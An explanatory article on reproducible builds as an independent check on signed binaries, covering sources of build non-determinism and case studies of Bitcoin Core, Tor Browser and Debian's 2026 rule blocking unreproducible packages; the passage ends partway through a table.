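# Reproducible Builds as an Independent Check on What Signed Binaries Contain

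## What a signature proves and what an independent rebuild adds

A reproducible build is a way of compiling software so that anyone who repeats the compilation gets an identical file, bit for bit. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler turns it into machine code, which computers run and which people can read only with great effort. Most users download the compiled program from a vendor, an app store or a Linux distribution, and rely on whoever compiled it. If the build is reproducible, other people can repeat it on their own machines and check that the source produces the file users download.

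Developers were making software build reproducibly before the practice had its current name. *Reproducible Builds, the first ten years* (Levsen, 2023) reports that the free C compiler GCC built reproducibly in the early 1990s. Developers of the Debian Linux distribution raised the idea in 2000 and again in 2007, when many of them thought it was impossible. Bitcoin's software became reproducible in 2011 and the Tor Project's anonymity browser in 2013. Work on Debian followed and grew into the Reproducible Builds project, which maintains the usual definition of a reproducible build and many of the tools.

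### From reviewed source to a server that runs only signed code

Suppose one developer changes a small server program written in C and a second developer reviews the change. The change goes into a version-control repository, which gives that exact state of the source an identifier. A build machine fetches this revision and runs the toolchain on it, meaning the compiler, the linker that joins the compiled pieces, and the libraries the program needs. This produces an artifact, the file that people will run. The build machine also computes the artifact's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. A hash made with the common SHA-256 method is 64 characters long for a file of any size, so two people can compare their copies of a very large program by comparing one line of text.

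A code signature is a cryptographic mark that a signer adds to a file using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the mark. The server in this example has the public key and will not start a program without a valid signature.

According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a code signature proves that nobody has modified the code since it was signed and identifies who controlled it at that moment. An attacker who intercepts the file on its way to the server therefore cannot alter it unnoticed. But the signature doesn't show how the file was made. The bulletin describes signers who also check a developer's authority, take extra steps to judge whether the code is trustworthy, and require two or more people to approve it. These people usually review a compiled file, though.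 They can confirm that it came from the build machine, but few of them could tell from the machine code whether it matches the source.

Suppose an attacker controls the build machine. The attacker can edit the source after the machine fetches it, swap the compiler, or patch the finished artifact. The repository still holds the clean source, so a second review finds nothing. The hash correctly matches the altered file, so once the signer signs it, the server's check succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to steal the key. Lamb and Zacchiroli, in *Reproducible Builds* (2021), cite the compromise of SolarWinds' Orion software, made public in December 2020, as a case of malicious code injected at build time. They also point to coerced engineers and to developers whose own computers have been secretly compromised.

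Stricter rules on the server offer limited protection. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1553.002 Code Signing* notes that lists of trusted publishers may miss malicious programs with valid signatures, while lists of individual hashes still catch files that are not on them. But a hash list works only if the expected hash comes from a source independent of the compromised machine.

For an AI company that wants to keep its model weights secret, the contents of any program that reads them matter more than who signed it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company can encrypt them in storage, but some software has to handle them unencrypted to run the model. This includes the inference server, which answers users' requests, and every library it loads. A few instructions added to this software could copy the weights somewhere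 else. Limits on outgoing network traffic might stop that, but a rule that only signed code may run would not, because the altered program would carry the company's own signature.

### What a rebuilder compares

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party, given the same source code, build environment and build instructions, "can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The parts of that definition do separate work:

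- **Source code** usually means a checkout at one specific revision, or an archive of the source. A loose version name is not enough if the files behind it can change.
- **Build environment** covers the dependencies and their exact versions, the configuration flags, and any settings of the machine that the build reads, such as its language. The project prefers a short list, and a rebuilder has reason to agree, since everything on it is something to copy.
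- **Build instructions** are the commands that turn the source into the artifact.
- **Specified artifacts** are the outputs people want: executables, packages, disk images. Build logs normally fall outside, so a log full of dates does no harm.

The software's authors or distributors decide what belongs to the environment and which artifacts count, so a project could make the rather weak claim that its build is reproducible given one directory name and one clock setting. Lamb and Zacchiroli use a stricter definition, under which every build from the same source and dependencies must give identical artifacts whatever the environment. The Reproducible Builds project has not settled the wording. In its *Collaborative Working Sessions*, participants agreed unanimously to separate the movement's goal from the technical definition, and several wanted to treat a build as a pure function, whose output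 depends only on the stated inputs. They did not agree on whether a build may fetch inputs over the network. The looser wording is tolerable for security as long as a second party can recreate the declared environment.

A second party also has to do the rebuild. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* reserves the term "verified reproducible" for results that someone has independently reproduced. Levsen describes many projects as reproducible in theory or in their own test systems, and says too few rebuilders check the files that users download.

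A rebuilder fetches the same revision, sets up the declared environment, runs the instructions and hashes the result. In Lamb and Zacchiroli's example, independent builders all get the checksum 0x1337 while the vendor's download has 0xBAAD, so the user should reject the download. In the example of the small server program, the altered file still has its valid signature, but its hash no longer matches the one that the clean source produces elsewhere. To hide the change, the attacker would have to simultaneously infect everyone who attempts the rebuild (Reproducible Builds, 2015). This is why the Apache Software Foundation stresses that the two builds should run on independently managed infrastructure. It requires reproducible builds from any project that wants automated build servers to sign its releases.

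None of this improves the source. A backdoor that slipped past the reviewers will turn up faithfully in every rebuild.

### Why two honest builds differ

Two honest people who compile the same source often get different files. Lamb and Zacchiroli sort the reasons into uncontrolled inputs, where details of the machine end up in the output, and non-determinism, where the build behaves differently from run to run even on one machine. Levsen reports that the Reproducible Builds project had catalogued 422 types of issue by 2023. His list of common reasons repeats "timestamps" several times, followed by build paths and "all the rest".

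Timestamps get into builds because programs often report when they were built, and because archive formats and documentation tools record dates by default. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* argues that the build date is meaningless because old source can be built later, so the date is a poor guide to which version a file contains. The best fix is to leave it out. Where a date has to stay, build tools can read it from the environment variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, given in seconds since the start of 1970 in universal time. The Reproducible Builds specification recommends setting this variable to the time the source last changed, such as the date of the latest changelog entry or commit. Tools then use that value instead of the current time. They can also "clamp" file dates, replacing any later date with the variable's value and leaving earlier ones alone.

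Lamb and Zacchiroli give the example of a C function that displays a program's version followed by `__DATE__`, a macro that the compiler replaces with the current date. Suppose the builder compiles it on 2 March 2026 and a rebuilder does so the next day, with everything else equal. The text in the two files differs by one character, so their hashes are unrelated. Suppose instead that both set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to 1672531200, which is midnight on 1 January 2023. GCC's *Environment Variables* documents that the compiler uses this value for `__DATE__` and `__TIME__`, so both files contain the same date. The letters below stand for hashes.

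| Build | SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH | Date inside the file | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, 2 March | not set | 2 March 2026 | A |
| Rebuilder, 3 March | not set | 3 March 2026 | B |
| Builder, 2 March | 1672531200 | 1 January 2023 | C |
| Rebuilder, 3 March | 1672531200 | 1 January 2023 | C |

If an attacker on the builder's machine now adds code to the program, the builder's hash will no longer be C, and the mismatch can reveal the change. Before the fix, a mismatch couldn't reveal tampering because the hashes differed even without it. U-Boot's *Reproducible builds* uses the same number for a real program, a boot loader that shows its build date when it starts.

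When a tool ignores the variable, a packager can strip or rewrite the dates afterwards, or run the tool under libfaketime, a library that intercepts requests for the time and returns a fixed answer. Libfaketime fails when the build relies on time differences, and the Reproducible Builds project reports that it interacted badly with parallel compilation in Tor Browser.

Build paths also cause differences between builds. Compilers record where the source files were on disk so that a debugger can find them, and C's `__FILE__` macro copies the path into error messages. The same program therefore differs when it is compiled in two people's home directories. Reproducible Builds' *Build path* describes the option `-ffile-prefix-map`, available since GCC 8 and Clang 10, which replaces the start of each path with a fixed string. The option fails for some packages because they store their compiler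 options in the output, and the option itself contains the original path. The fallback is for everyone to build in the same directory.

File order is easier to overlook. Most filesystems do not guarantee the order in which they list a directory's files, so the output can differ between builds that link or archive files in that order. Sorting the list solves this only if everybody sorts the same way, which depends on the locale, the machine's language and regional settings. Reproducible Builds' *Locales* notes that the French locale ignores capitalization when sorting, while the "C" locale sorts by byte value. Locale also affects date formats and character encoding, and the time zone changes any printed time. Builds usually set both to fixed values.

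A packager of the disk tool duperemove wrote to the project's mailing list after trying to sort its source files and still facing 24,000 lines of differences. In *Need Help with duperemove in Debian*, Clobus suggested trying opposite file orders. Lamb found that adding one `sort` function to one line of the build file made the package reproducible, so a large difference can evidently have a small cause.

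Real randomness can also make builds differ. When a build runs tasks in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect the artifact, as can the arbitrary order in which some languages go through a table of data. Sorting the results before writing them out fixes both problems. GCC also generates random names for certain internal symbols, which have to differ between files. Its `-frandom-seed` option makes the names repeatable. GCC's documentation recommends a different seed for every file, and Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* suggests using the file's name. Removing all randomness would be a mistake, however. The mailing-list message *mitigating non-determinism* warns that some packages create cryptographic keys while they build. If the random numbers were predictable, outsiders could recreate those private keys and sign malicious content.

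Instead of fixing the causes of non-determinism one by one, a project can run every build inside a sealed, standard environment, as Bitcoin and Tor did early on. Lamb and Zacchiroli consider this second best because it slows builds, restricts developers' choice of tools and leaves most of the non-determinism in place. The restriction may be less of a burden for a company that already controls its developers' tools than for volunteers.

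When the hashes still differ, the program diffoscope unpacks both artifacts layer by layer and shows the differences in readable form. Someone then has to judge them, and GNU's *Reproducible Builds* notes that even a probably harmless difference can take work to investigate. The practical reason to require bit-for-bit equality is that a machine can then do the comparison, and nobody has to decide which differences to accept.

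### Identical files and identical results

People who work with AI models often use "reproducibility" in a different sense, to mean getting the same numbers when a model runs twice. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, does not guarantee this across releases or platforms, or between ordinary processors and graphics processors, even with identical random seeds, according to its documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026). One reason is that computers round, so a result can depend on the order of addition, which differs between routines. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 rounds to −10²⁰. NVIDIA's cuDNN library may also time several routines and pick the fastest, which can change between runs on the same machine. PyTorch has settings that force deterministic routines where they exist,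 though these are often slower.

Those settings do nothing for the build, and a perfect build does nothing for the arithmetic. Two servers can run byte-identical copies of PyTorch and return slightly different numbers. In the other direction, a server that secretly copies its weights can return exactly the numbers that an honest one would, so matching outputs are no evidence of a clean program. The question of whether a binary corresponds to its source concerns the file alone, and a rebuilder can answer it without running the model or having the weights. (Compiling GPU code with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, brings further causes of difference in the files themselves.)

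### What to trust in place of one build machine

Engineers who accept that a signature cannot verify the build still disagree about the remedy. One answer is to add more builders. Lamb and Zacchiroli sketch a community of semi-trusted parties who each publish their checksum, with users accepting the one that at least half report. An attacker would then have to take over half the community, which is strong protection unless the builders share an administrator or a cloud account.

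The builders might also share a compiler. In the 1984 lecture from which the same article starts, Ken Thompson warned that scrutinizing source code cannot protect anyone from untrusted code. A corrupted compiler could insert the same backdoor on every builder's machine, and the builds would still match perfectly. On this view, the toolchain needs checking before a match means much.

Others would harden a single builder so that even its operators find it difficult to interfere, and have it issue a provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of which source, builder and steps produced an artifact. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, addresses the threat of a build from modified source by comparing the attestation with what the package's users expect. This approach requires far fewer changes to the software, since nobody has to remove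 every stray timestamp. But Reproducible Builds' *Formal definition* notes that a signed build record does not by itself show that a build is reproducible, as each repetition could give a different result. The disagreement is largely over whether an attestation from a well-guarded builder is enough without a second build to check it.

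## How Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser release only what several people have built

Bitcoin Core and Tor Browser were among the first projects to have several builders produce each release instead of guarding a single builder. Bitcoin Core lets people hold bitcoins and check the network's transactions on their own computers. Tor Browser is a version of Firefox that hides who is visiting a website. Tampered copies could steal Bitcoin Core users' money or reveal who Tor Browser's users are.

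### The case against relying on one builder

Bitcoin Magazine's *What Is Gitian Building* illustrates the risk of relying on one person's builds with the example of Van der Laan, the maintainer who published Bitcoin Core's programs at the time. An attacker might break into Van der Laan's computer and replace the compiler with one that adds code to steal bitcoins. Van der Laan might also publish a malicious version, either under duress or by choice. Users probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

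The argument applies even if developers are honest, because a developer who cannot steal users' money alone is less worth hacking or threatening. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* gives a similar reason: outsiders have less incentive to pressure release engineers into adding backdoors, and developers are under less pressure to run a perfectly secure build machine. Developers who compile a program themselves can be sure what is in it only if their machine is clean. Schoen and Perry, in *Why and How of Reproducible Builds*, expect some developers to object that compiling it themselves is enough.

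In Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* (2013), Mike Perry, who developed Tor Browser's reproducible build system, concluded that it was no longer possible to secure a signing key, or even an offline build machine. He noted that governments stockpile undisclosed software flaws and the means to exploit them. The Stuxnet and Flame malware showed that some of these attacks reach computers with no network connection, for example through USB devices. A large program also depends on a lot of other software, and malware can enter the build through any of it. Attackers have a strong incentive to try, since one infected build machine could send malware to hundreds of millions of computers in a single signed update.

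Perry adds that browser makers would struggle to isolate their build machines even if isolation worked. To make Windows browsers faster, they run a first version on popular websites, record which parts of the program run the most, and give the record to the compiler. Data from the open internet therefore shapes the final machine code.

Perry's remedy is to let anyone download the source anonymously over Tor, build it and compare the result. Attackers cannot target the machines of people they cannot identify, and those people can report a mismatch under a pseudonym. A fixed group of well-known builders only partly answers Perry's argument, because an attacker who can break into any one machine can presumably break into five whose owners are known. Perry also expected Google, Apple and Microsoft to be distributing state-sponsored malware "in short order". The SolarWinds attack was of the kind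 Perry described, but it came seven years later and at a different company.

### Gitian and the move to Guix

devrandom (2011), in *Add gitian build descriptor so that bitcoin can be built deterministically*, proposed the first such recipe for Bitcoin. Gitian is a tool that compiles software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can have the same settings for everyone. Each builder gives it a descriptor, a file that lists the Ubuntu Linux version, the source code and the commands to run. Gitian creates the machine, runs the commands, and saves the result with a record of the version and hash of every package on the machine. The name, clock and build directory of the virtual machine are fixed, which removes several of the usual differences at once. The builders then signed and uploaded their results. According to Bitcoin Core's *Gitian building*, the project accepted a build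 only if the results of several developers matched.

The virtual machine could still vary between builders. In the interview *Reproducible Build Systems*, Dong (2020), the developer who led the move away from Gitian, explains that builders could get different Ubuntu packages depending on when they downloaded them. In *Include all build environment dependencies in gitian descriptors*, gdm85 (2014) reported being unable to match Bitcoin 0.9.1, apparently for this reason, and was writing scripts to restore the package versions that earlier builders had recorded. Gitian was also hard to run, which weakens security if volunteers give up on rebuilding. When Dong first tried it on Arch Linux, things broke, and the only easy route was Docker on Ubuntu.

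Dong objected mainly to the tools themselves. In an earlier talk, *Bitcoin build systems and bitcoin build system security*, Dong pointed out that all the builders downloaded the same compiled tools from Ubuntu's servers. Thompson's warning about a shared compiler therefore applied, and the builds could be "reproducibly malicious".

Bitcoin Core replaced Gitian with Guix, a package manager that builds software from source by default. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes how Guix records and uniquely identifies every input to a package and compiles each package in isolation. The `guix time-machine` command sets all the tools to one chosen revision, so people who build months apart use the same compiler and libraries. Guix can also build most of these tools from a small set of precompiled programs, which reduces what builders have to trust. Bitcoin Core merged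 Guix support in July 2019, as Bitcoin Magazine's *Guix Makes Bitcoin Core Development Trustless* reports, and has based its release signatures on Guix builds since version 22.0.

Dong's Guix builds of the Windows version ran but differed massively from each other. The finished programs were too messy to show why, so Dong worked backwards through the intermediate files and traced the fault to the C++ standard library that comes with version 8 of the GCC compiler. The compiled pieces inside the library file were identical in every build, but their order varied because a script had packed them without sorting them. Another Windows tool named its output files after its own process number, which the operating system assigns afresh each time.

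### How a Bitcoin Core release happens

Bitcoin Core's *Release Process* gives the present procedure. In outline:

1. A maintainer marks the exact source revision with a signed tag.
2. Each builder checks out that tag and compiles it with Guix for the supported systems, including Linux, Windows and macOS.
3. Each builder lists the hashes of the resulting files, signs the list with a personal key, and submits both to a public repository called guix.sigs.
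4. When at least three builders' signed results match for Windows and for macOS, the people who hold the project's keys for those systems create code signatures.
5. The builders attach these signatures to their own copies, hash all the files again and publish a second signed list.
6. After six or more people have built the release and their results match, a maintainer combines their signatures into one file and uploads it with the programs.

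In *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, Kaburu describes the comparison from a volunteer's side. Kaburu built version 31.0 in April 2026 and submitted a list of hashes. A bot posted a table comparing them with everyone else's and marking each as matching, missing or different, and a maintainer then approved the submission. Maintainers seem to apply the thresholds of three and six themselves, since the instructions for uploading a release are a list of manual steps. If a maintainer published early, anyone could count the signatures in the combined file and see that there were too few.

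Mike Schmidt, who runs Brink, an organization that supports Bitcoin development, writes in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* that the official programs are the common result of "dozens of independent builders". This suggests that the number of builders is usually well above six, but he gives no count for any one release. The project's list of builder keys had 56 entries in June 2022, which is consistent with dozens. However, the list covers people who have signed up over time, so it doesn't show how many built a particular version.

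Some of the builders have never written code for Bitcoin Core. In the interview with Dong, co-host Murch welcomes this because they are not part of the "developer cabal". A builder who has never read the source can still catch a maintainer who publishes a binary that doesn't match it.

The procedure doesn't seem to slow releases much. The maintainer Michael Ford, who writes as fanquake, kept a public timetable for the latest major version. On 26 October 2026, Ford announced in *Release Schedule for 32.1* (fanquake, 2026) that last-minute problems had ruled out version 32.0, which was already tagged, and that 32.1 would replace it. The 32.1 binaries were available two days later.

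### Signatures that sit inside the file

Windows and macOS look for a code signature inside the program file, and rebuilders don't have the private key needed to make one. If the key holder embeds a signature, the published file contains bytes that the rebuilders' copies lack, so the hashes differ. Giving every builder the key would restore the match, but then any of them could sign malware.

Bitcoin Core solves this with detached signatures, which are code signatures that the key holder publishes as separate files. The builders first compile the program without a signature and check that their copies match. The key holder then signs one of the matching copies and uploads only the signature. Finally, each builder runs a command that inserts the signature into their own copy in the same way every time. The letters below stand for the hashes of a Windows program.

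| Stage | Key holder's copy | Other builders' copies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has compiled the program | A | A |
| The key holder has embedded the signature | B | A |
| The others have attached the published signature | B | B |

The first round of attestations covers the unsigned program and the second covers the signed one, and both are necessary. With the first round alone, users would know that the unsigned program matched the source, but they download the signed one, and a dishonest key holder could have changed something else while signing it. In the second round, each builder starts from a clean copy and adds only the published signature. The result will match the signed program only if that program contains no other changes. The README of the Bitcoin Core attestation repository therefore tells people to check their downloads against the second-round attestations.

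In the second round, anyone can attach a published signature without a signing certificate. Kaburu's guide, unlike the official procedure, assigns that round to builders with Apple or Microsoft certificates and only the first to community builders. If many volunteers stop after the first round, fewer people vouch for the files that users download.

Detached signatures also work with Apple's new notarization requirement. For macOS to run an app without a warning, the developer now has to submit it to Apple and add the ticket that Apple returns. Bitcoin Core's *guix* discussion of this change explains that the signer includes the ticket with the detached signature, so the other builders work as before.

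### Tor Browser's build system

Tor adopted Gitian for the 3.0 series of its browser in 2013. The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*, also from that year, describes how the builders worked. Gitian ran only on Ubuntu, so they compiled the Windows and macOS versions there too, with compilers that produce programs for other systems. For each version, they built Tor and the libraries it needs, then Firefox, and then combined the two with add-ons and translations to make the finished browser. A script listed the hashes of all the finished files, and each builder signed the list separately.

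Perry wanted several signatures because a single signing key would be another target for theft. But the design allowed any number of signers and did not require a fixed number of matches, so it was looser than Bitcoin Core's current rule of six. The Mac builds also had the shared-compiler problem, since all builders used the same precompiled compiler from one outside developer, Ray Donnelly.

Like Bitcoin, Tor had trouble with Ubuntu's changing packages. Gitian's records listed every package and soon went out of date, so Tor replaced them with a list of source versions and hashes inside each browser download. Someone could then rebuild an old version later if Ubuntu's newer tools still gave the same output. Gitian also failed unpredictably, though restarting the build often fixed the problem. Dong recalls that Tor later abandoned Gitian for its own tool.

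Perry's team found the cause of most of its mismatches. Some came from unsorted files and differing locales. Gitian's fake clock did not control milliseconds, which the Firefox build wrote into some libraries, so the team set those fields to zero. Embedded signatures also caused mismatches. To meet a US government standard for cryptographic software, the Firefox build created a new key each time, signed some libraries with it and discarded the private half, so the signatures differed in every build. Perry considered them useless against a real attacker and left them out of the release.

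The team couldn't explain one remaining difference, three bytes that changed at random in the Windows version. It overwrote them with fixed values and recalculated the file's checksum. A commenter on the post suspected a timestamp in the Windows program's header, and a reply pointed to bug reports with other theories and an apparent fix. Three bytes leave little room for a backdoor, so the risk was probably small. Still, overwriting unexplained differences is a bad habit for a project whose security depends on noticing them.

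### What a build costs

Perry spent more than two months working full time, including some nights and weekends, on making Tor Browser reproducible. Tor Browser was unusually hard because Firefox had to be compiled for four combinations of operating system and processor, and Perry expected an ordinary Linux package to take far less time.

Repeating a finished build takes much less work. Kaburu recommends a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and at least 50 gigabytes of free disk space for building all the Linux and Windows versions of Bitcoin Core, and expects the build to take four to eight hours on eight processor cores. In another Bitcoin Core discussion, *guix* (2025), a developer reported a build that took 1 hour and 33 minutes. A volunteer with a good desktop computer can therefore repeat the build overnight.

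To build the Mac version, volunteers need Apple's software development kit, a set of files for compiling Mac programs. Dong notes that Apple provides it only to people who log in with a developer account. Kaburu treats getting the kit as optional, and a volunteer who skips it submits no hashes for macOS. The Mac files may therefore get fewer independent checks than the Linux ones. All builders also use the same closed kit, so matching builds are no evidence that its contents are harmless.

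Volunteers may also share more of their setup than they realize. Kaburu's guide sets up the build with a recipe that Ford maintains, which saves newcomers a lot of trouble. The old Gitian guide advised against using someone else's ready-made virtual machine, to avoid "contaminating" the build. Kaburu's readers construct the environment themselves, but a fault in the recipe would still affect everyone who follows it.

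### Who checks the attestations

The builders and the bot compare hashes before a release. After the release, users can check their download themselves, a step Bitcoin Core's *Download* page calls optional but highly recommended. A user hashes the downloaded file, looks for that hash in the published list, picks a few builders to trust, imports their public keys, and checks that those builders signed the list. Dong would choose builders who are adversarial enough towards each other that they wouldn't collude to lie.

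Checking several builders' signatures is a lot to ask of someone who wants to install a program. In Bitcoin Core's *Stop the GPG verification madness* (2022), a user complained that the project's scripts could import only 27 of the 56 builder keys from public key servers. The standard checking tool also does not clearly report success when some keys are missing, and the user linked to another project's installer as an example of the poor workarounds this leads to. In 2013, Tor's users had to rename each signature file by hand because the tool could not check several signatures on one document. Bitcoin Core now offers a script that automates much of the checking, but users still have to decide whom to trust. People who install Bitcoin Core as a Snap, a package format for Linux, cannot follow the procedure because the Snap tool offers no easy way to see what a package contains.

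Schmidt accepts that most people will never compare hashes and says they don't need to, because the builders' work protects everyone. That is largely true of an attack on the build machine, which the other builders would expose before release, but less true of an attack on the download. If someone broke into the website and replaced the file for every visitor, the few who check would soon raise the alarm. An attacker who sent a false file only to one user who doesn't check could go undetected.

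*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) takes a stricter view than Schmidt, arguing that users gain nothing from reproducibility until independent verifiers rebuild the software and package managers or app stores warn users about files that do not match, or block them. Bitcoin Core has independent verifiers, but it has never had automatic updates because its developers don't want any group to be able to push code to every user. The person who downloads a bad file therefore has to decide whether to reject it.

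## How Debian rebuilds its packages and blocks those that do not match

Bitcoin Core's builders all compile one program in one prescribed environment. Such an environment would soon be out of date for Debian, whose volunteers maintain tens of thousands of interdependent packages that change constantly. Debian therefore compiles each package with the current tools and records exactly which ones it used, so that rebuilders can recreate the environment later. It also publishes packages before comparing rebuilds, whereas Bitcoin Core waits for six matching results before a release.

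### From five packages to most of the archive

In 2007, Martin Uecker asked Debian's developers to require packages that anyone could rebuild bit for bit. *Stretching reproducible builds* (Holger and Lunar, 2015) quotes his message. Organized work began at Debian's 2013 conference. According to notes from the meeting there, five maintainers had offered one package each, but none was reproducible yet. The contents of hello, a small demonstration package, needed only one change, an option that stops the compression tool gzip from storing a timestamp.

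Edge (2015) reported in *Lots of progress for Debian's reproducible builds* that by January 2015, more than 80% of Debian's packages, over 17,000, built reproducibly with an experimental set of tools. Progress was quick because many packages share packaging tools, so repairing one tool could fix many packages. Edge thought that Debian 9 might be entirely reproducible. When it was released in 2017, 93.2% of its packages built reproducibly in tests, according to Levsen's (2026) slides, *reproduce.debian.net*.

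Since 2017, Debian's policy has been that packages "should" build reproducibly. According to the Debian Wiki, Debian did not change this to "must" because more than 1,250 packages in the coming release still failed in October 2018, and it would have had to fix or drop them all at once.

These percentages came from test builds that the project compared with each other. Checking the files that Debian distributes took longer, partly because a rebuilder needs old versions of other packages. Debian keeps those on snapshot.debian.org, and Reproducible Builds (2024) listed repairing that server as a requirement for rebuilders. The project's own rebuilder, reproduce.debian.net, started in the second half of 2024.

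### What happens in a rebuild

When a Debian build machine compiles a source package, it produces a .buildinfo file and one or more binary packages, the files that users install. According to Edge, the .buildinfo file lists the name and version of every package the build required, the directory in which the build ran, and the hashes of the resulting binary packages. Someone else can therefore use it to recreate the build environment and check whether they get the same result.

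A program called rebuilderd organizes the rebuilding. The developer kpcyrd began it in 2019, and Arch Linux and Fedora rebuilders also use it. The program monitors what Debian publishes and groups the binary packages that came from the same build (kpcyrd, 2025, *rebuilderd 0.23.1 and debian-repro-status 0.3.1*). A central server then assigns each group to a worker machine.

The worker runs debrebuild, which reads the .buildinfo file and calls three other programs. First, debootsnap finds the listed package versions in the snapshot archive. Then mmdebstrap installs them as a minimal Debian system, and sbuild compiles the source inside it. If the original build used a compiler that Debian has since replaced, the worker fetches the old one.

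Finding the right versions is difficult because the snapshot archive stores Debian's state at many moments. According to the Debian Wiki, a 2015 program called srebuild looked for one moment when every listed version was available. A later service, metasnap.debian.net, takes a .buildinfo file and returns the snapshots that contain its packages. *Verification Builds and Snapshots For Debian* (2023) suggested adding this information to the .buildinfo file itself, so that rebuilders would no longer depend on the lookup service.

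Finally, the worker compares the new binary packages with the ones Debian distributes. *rebuilderd release and DiVOC Arch Linux Rebuilding workshop* describes the first version of rebuilderd, which marked a match as GOOD and every other outcome as BAD. A BAD result can therefore also mean that a download failed or the build crashed. Even when the build finishes and the bytes differ, a stray timestamp is a much more likely cause than an attack.

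The automated comparison leaves out the packages that hold debugging information, which most people never install. Paul Gevers (2026) of Debian's release team points out in a message to developers that this can hide the cause of a mismatch. Programs contain a build ID, a fingerprint that the linker calculates before Debian moves the debugging information into its own package. If two builds differ only in that information, their main programs still get different IDs. The maintainer sees that the IDs differ, but the cause is in a package that the comparison left out.

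### Copying the environment or changing it

Since 2015 the Reproducible Builds project has also run a stress test on Debian packages. It builds each package more than once, changing conditions such as the clock or the language settings between builds to find out what affects the result. Reproducible Builds' *Build network performance stats* (2025) recorded 6,427 packages tested in 24 hours on ordinary Intel and AMD processors, which Debian calls amd64. The average test took under nine minutes.

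A rebuild for reproduce.debian.net copies the original build environment as closely as the .buildinfo file allows. A program that stores the path of its build directory passes the rebuild, because the worker uses the recorded directory, but fails any stress test that changes the directory.

Gevers notes that some people call the rebuild the easy test, but defends it as the one that matters to users, who want to know whether the binaries they have can be reproduced. This seems right for security, because the stress test compares its own builds with each other and so can't detect an altered file from a compromised Debian build machine. The stress test is more useful to developers, who learn which packages might stop matching when conditions change.

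The Debian Release Team's *Reproducible builds* lists the differences between the original build and a rebuild that packages have to tolerate, including the system time, the processor model, the number of cores, the kernel version and the order of files on disk. Some differences come from the rebuilding tools. For example, Debian's build machines have the package installer apt available, but rebuilders leave it out because the .buildinfo file doesn't list it. The rebuild of version 13 of the GCC compiler failed because its build needed apt without declaring it.

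### The rule of May 2026

New versions of Debian packages first go to the unstable branch. Migration software moves them to the testing branch once they pass a series of checks, and testing eventually becomes the next stable release. The current stable release is trixie. The current testing branch is forky, and *reproduce.debian.net*, BornHack's announcement of a talk by Levsen, gives 2027 as forky's release year.

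On 9 May 2026 the Debian release team added reproducibility to these checks. Its *bits from the release team* announced the next day that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The migration software now keeps a package out of testing if it is new to testing and reproduce.debian.net cannot reproduce it, or if the version in testing was reproducible and the new one isn't.

Packages that already failed can stay in forky, where Levsen's slides from the same day show 512 source packages that failed on amd64. The team doesn't yet treat these failures as serious enough to delay a release or remove a package automatically. It can also ignore results from particular processor types, and reproduce.debian.net did not rebuild any packages for two of them, s390x and loong64. The rule doesn't cover unstable, so its users can install a package before anyone has rebuilt it. It also doesn't cover security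 updates for trixie, which reach users without passing through testing.

The rule makes an attack on a build machine harder. If an attacker altered a package that used to match, the rebuild would expose a regression and the package would get stuck in unstable. An attacker who knows this would pick one of the several hundred packages that never matched, because another mismatch there would not be a sign of tampering.

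Maintainers can ask for an exception by filing a bug report that explains why they cannot fix the problem. Members of the Debian Release Team then enter exceptions in files that the migration software reads. In late November 2026, one member's file contained a single active exception to the reproducibility check, which had covered the Linux kernel since 27 June. The entry names no version, so it covers every new kernel. It appears under the heading "Hacks" and has no explanation.

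Exempting the kernel is unfortunate. The Debian Wiki calls kernels the ultimate target of a rootkit (malware that hides itself from the rest of the system) because a malicious kernel can conceal anything from the programs that run on it.

The same file keeps dozens of finished exceptions, which show what the rule has run into:

| Package | What it is | When the exception ended | Reason in the file |
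|---|---|---|---|
| glibc, openssh and others | Basic system software | June 2026 | They also produce small packages for Debian's installer, which the checks could not yet handle |
| sourmash | Tool for comparing DNA sequences | June 2026 | The rebuilder used a different kind of filesystem |
| tomcat11 | Web server for Java programs | June 2026 | "toolchain flakes?" |
| gcc-15 and gcc-16 | Compilers | September 2026 | A chat discussion |
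| ggml | Library for running AI models | September 2026 | An email |
| rust-coreutils | Basic command-line tools | October 2026 | Profile-guided optimization |

Most of these exceptions covered only one version. The mapping program QGIS, for instance, needed one for version 3.44.13 in August and another for 3.44.14 a few days later. This limit is sensible because a permanent exception would give maintainers little reason to fix anything.

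Perry had blamed profile-guided optimization, which relies on a record from a trial run, for making browser builds hard to isolate. In its comment on rust-coreutils, the release team says the matter needs a broader discussion and shouldn't hold back individual packages. The technique does not always prevent reproducibility. A reader who commented on Edge's article pointed out that a trial run that always behaves the same way produces the same record.

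The comments with question marks are more worrying. The team let tomcat11 through on a guess about flaky tools, and did the same for two versions of Python with the comment "toolchain randomness?". These guesses are probably correct, and people may have found the causes of other failures in chats that the file only mentions. But if the team lets a mismatch through as a flake before anyone has explained it, it might let an attacker's change through too.

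Levsen argues that reaching 100% reproducibility is now a political decision, no longer a technical one. In his slides, he proposes a goal of zero unreproducible packages for duke, the release after forky, and he expects to be "rather liberal" about forky. For a few packages that are hard to make reproducible, he would use a list of permitted failures and shorten it over time.

### How much of Debian matches

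Levsen's May 2026 figures count the packages that reproduce.debian.net rebuilt identically. A Debian suite is a branch of the archive or a set of updates for a branch. The column for all processors covers packages where the same file works on every processor, such as scripts and documentation.

| Suite | Matching on amd64 | Failing source packages | Matching, all processors | Failing source packages |
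|---|---|---|---|---|
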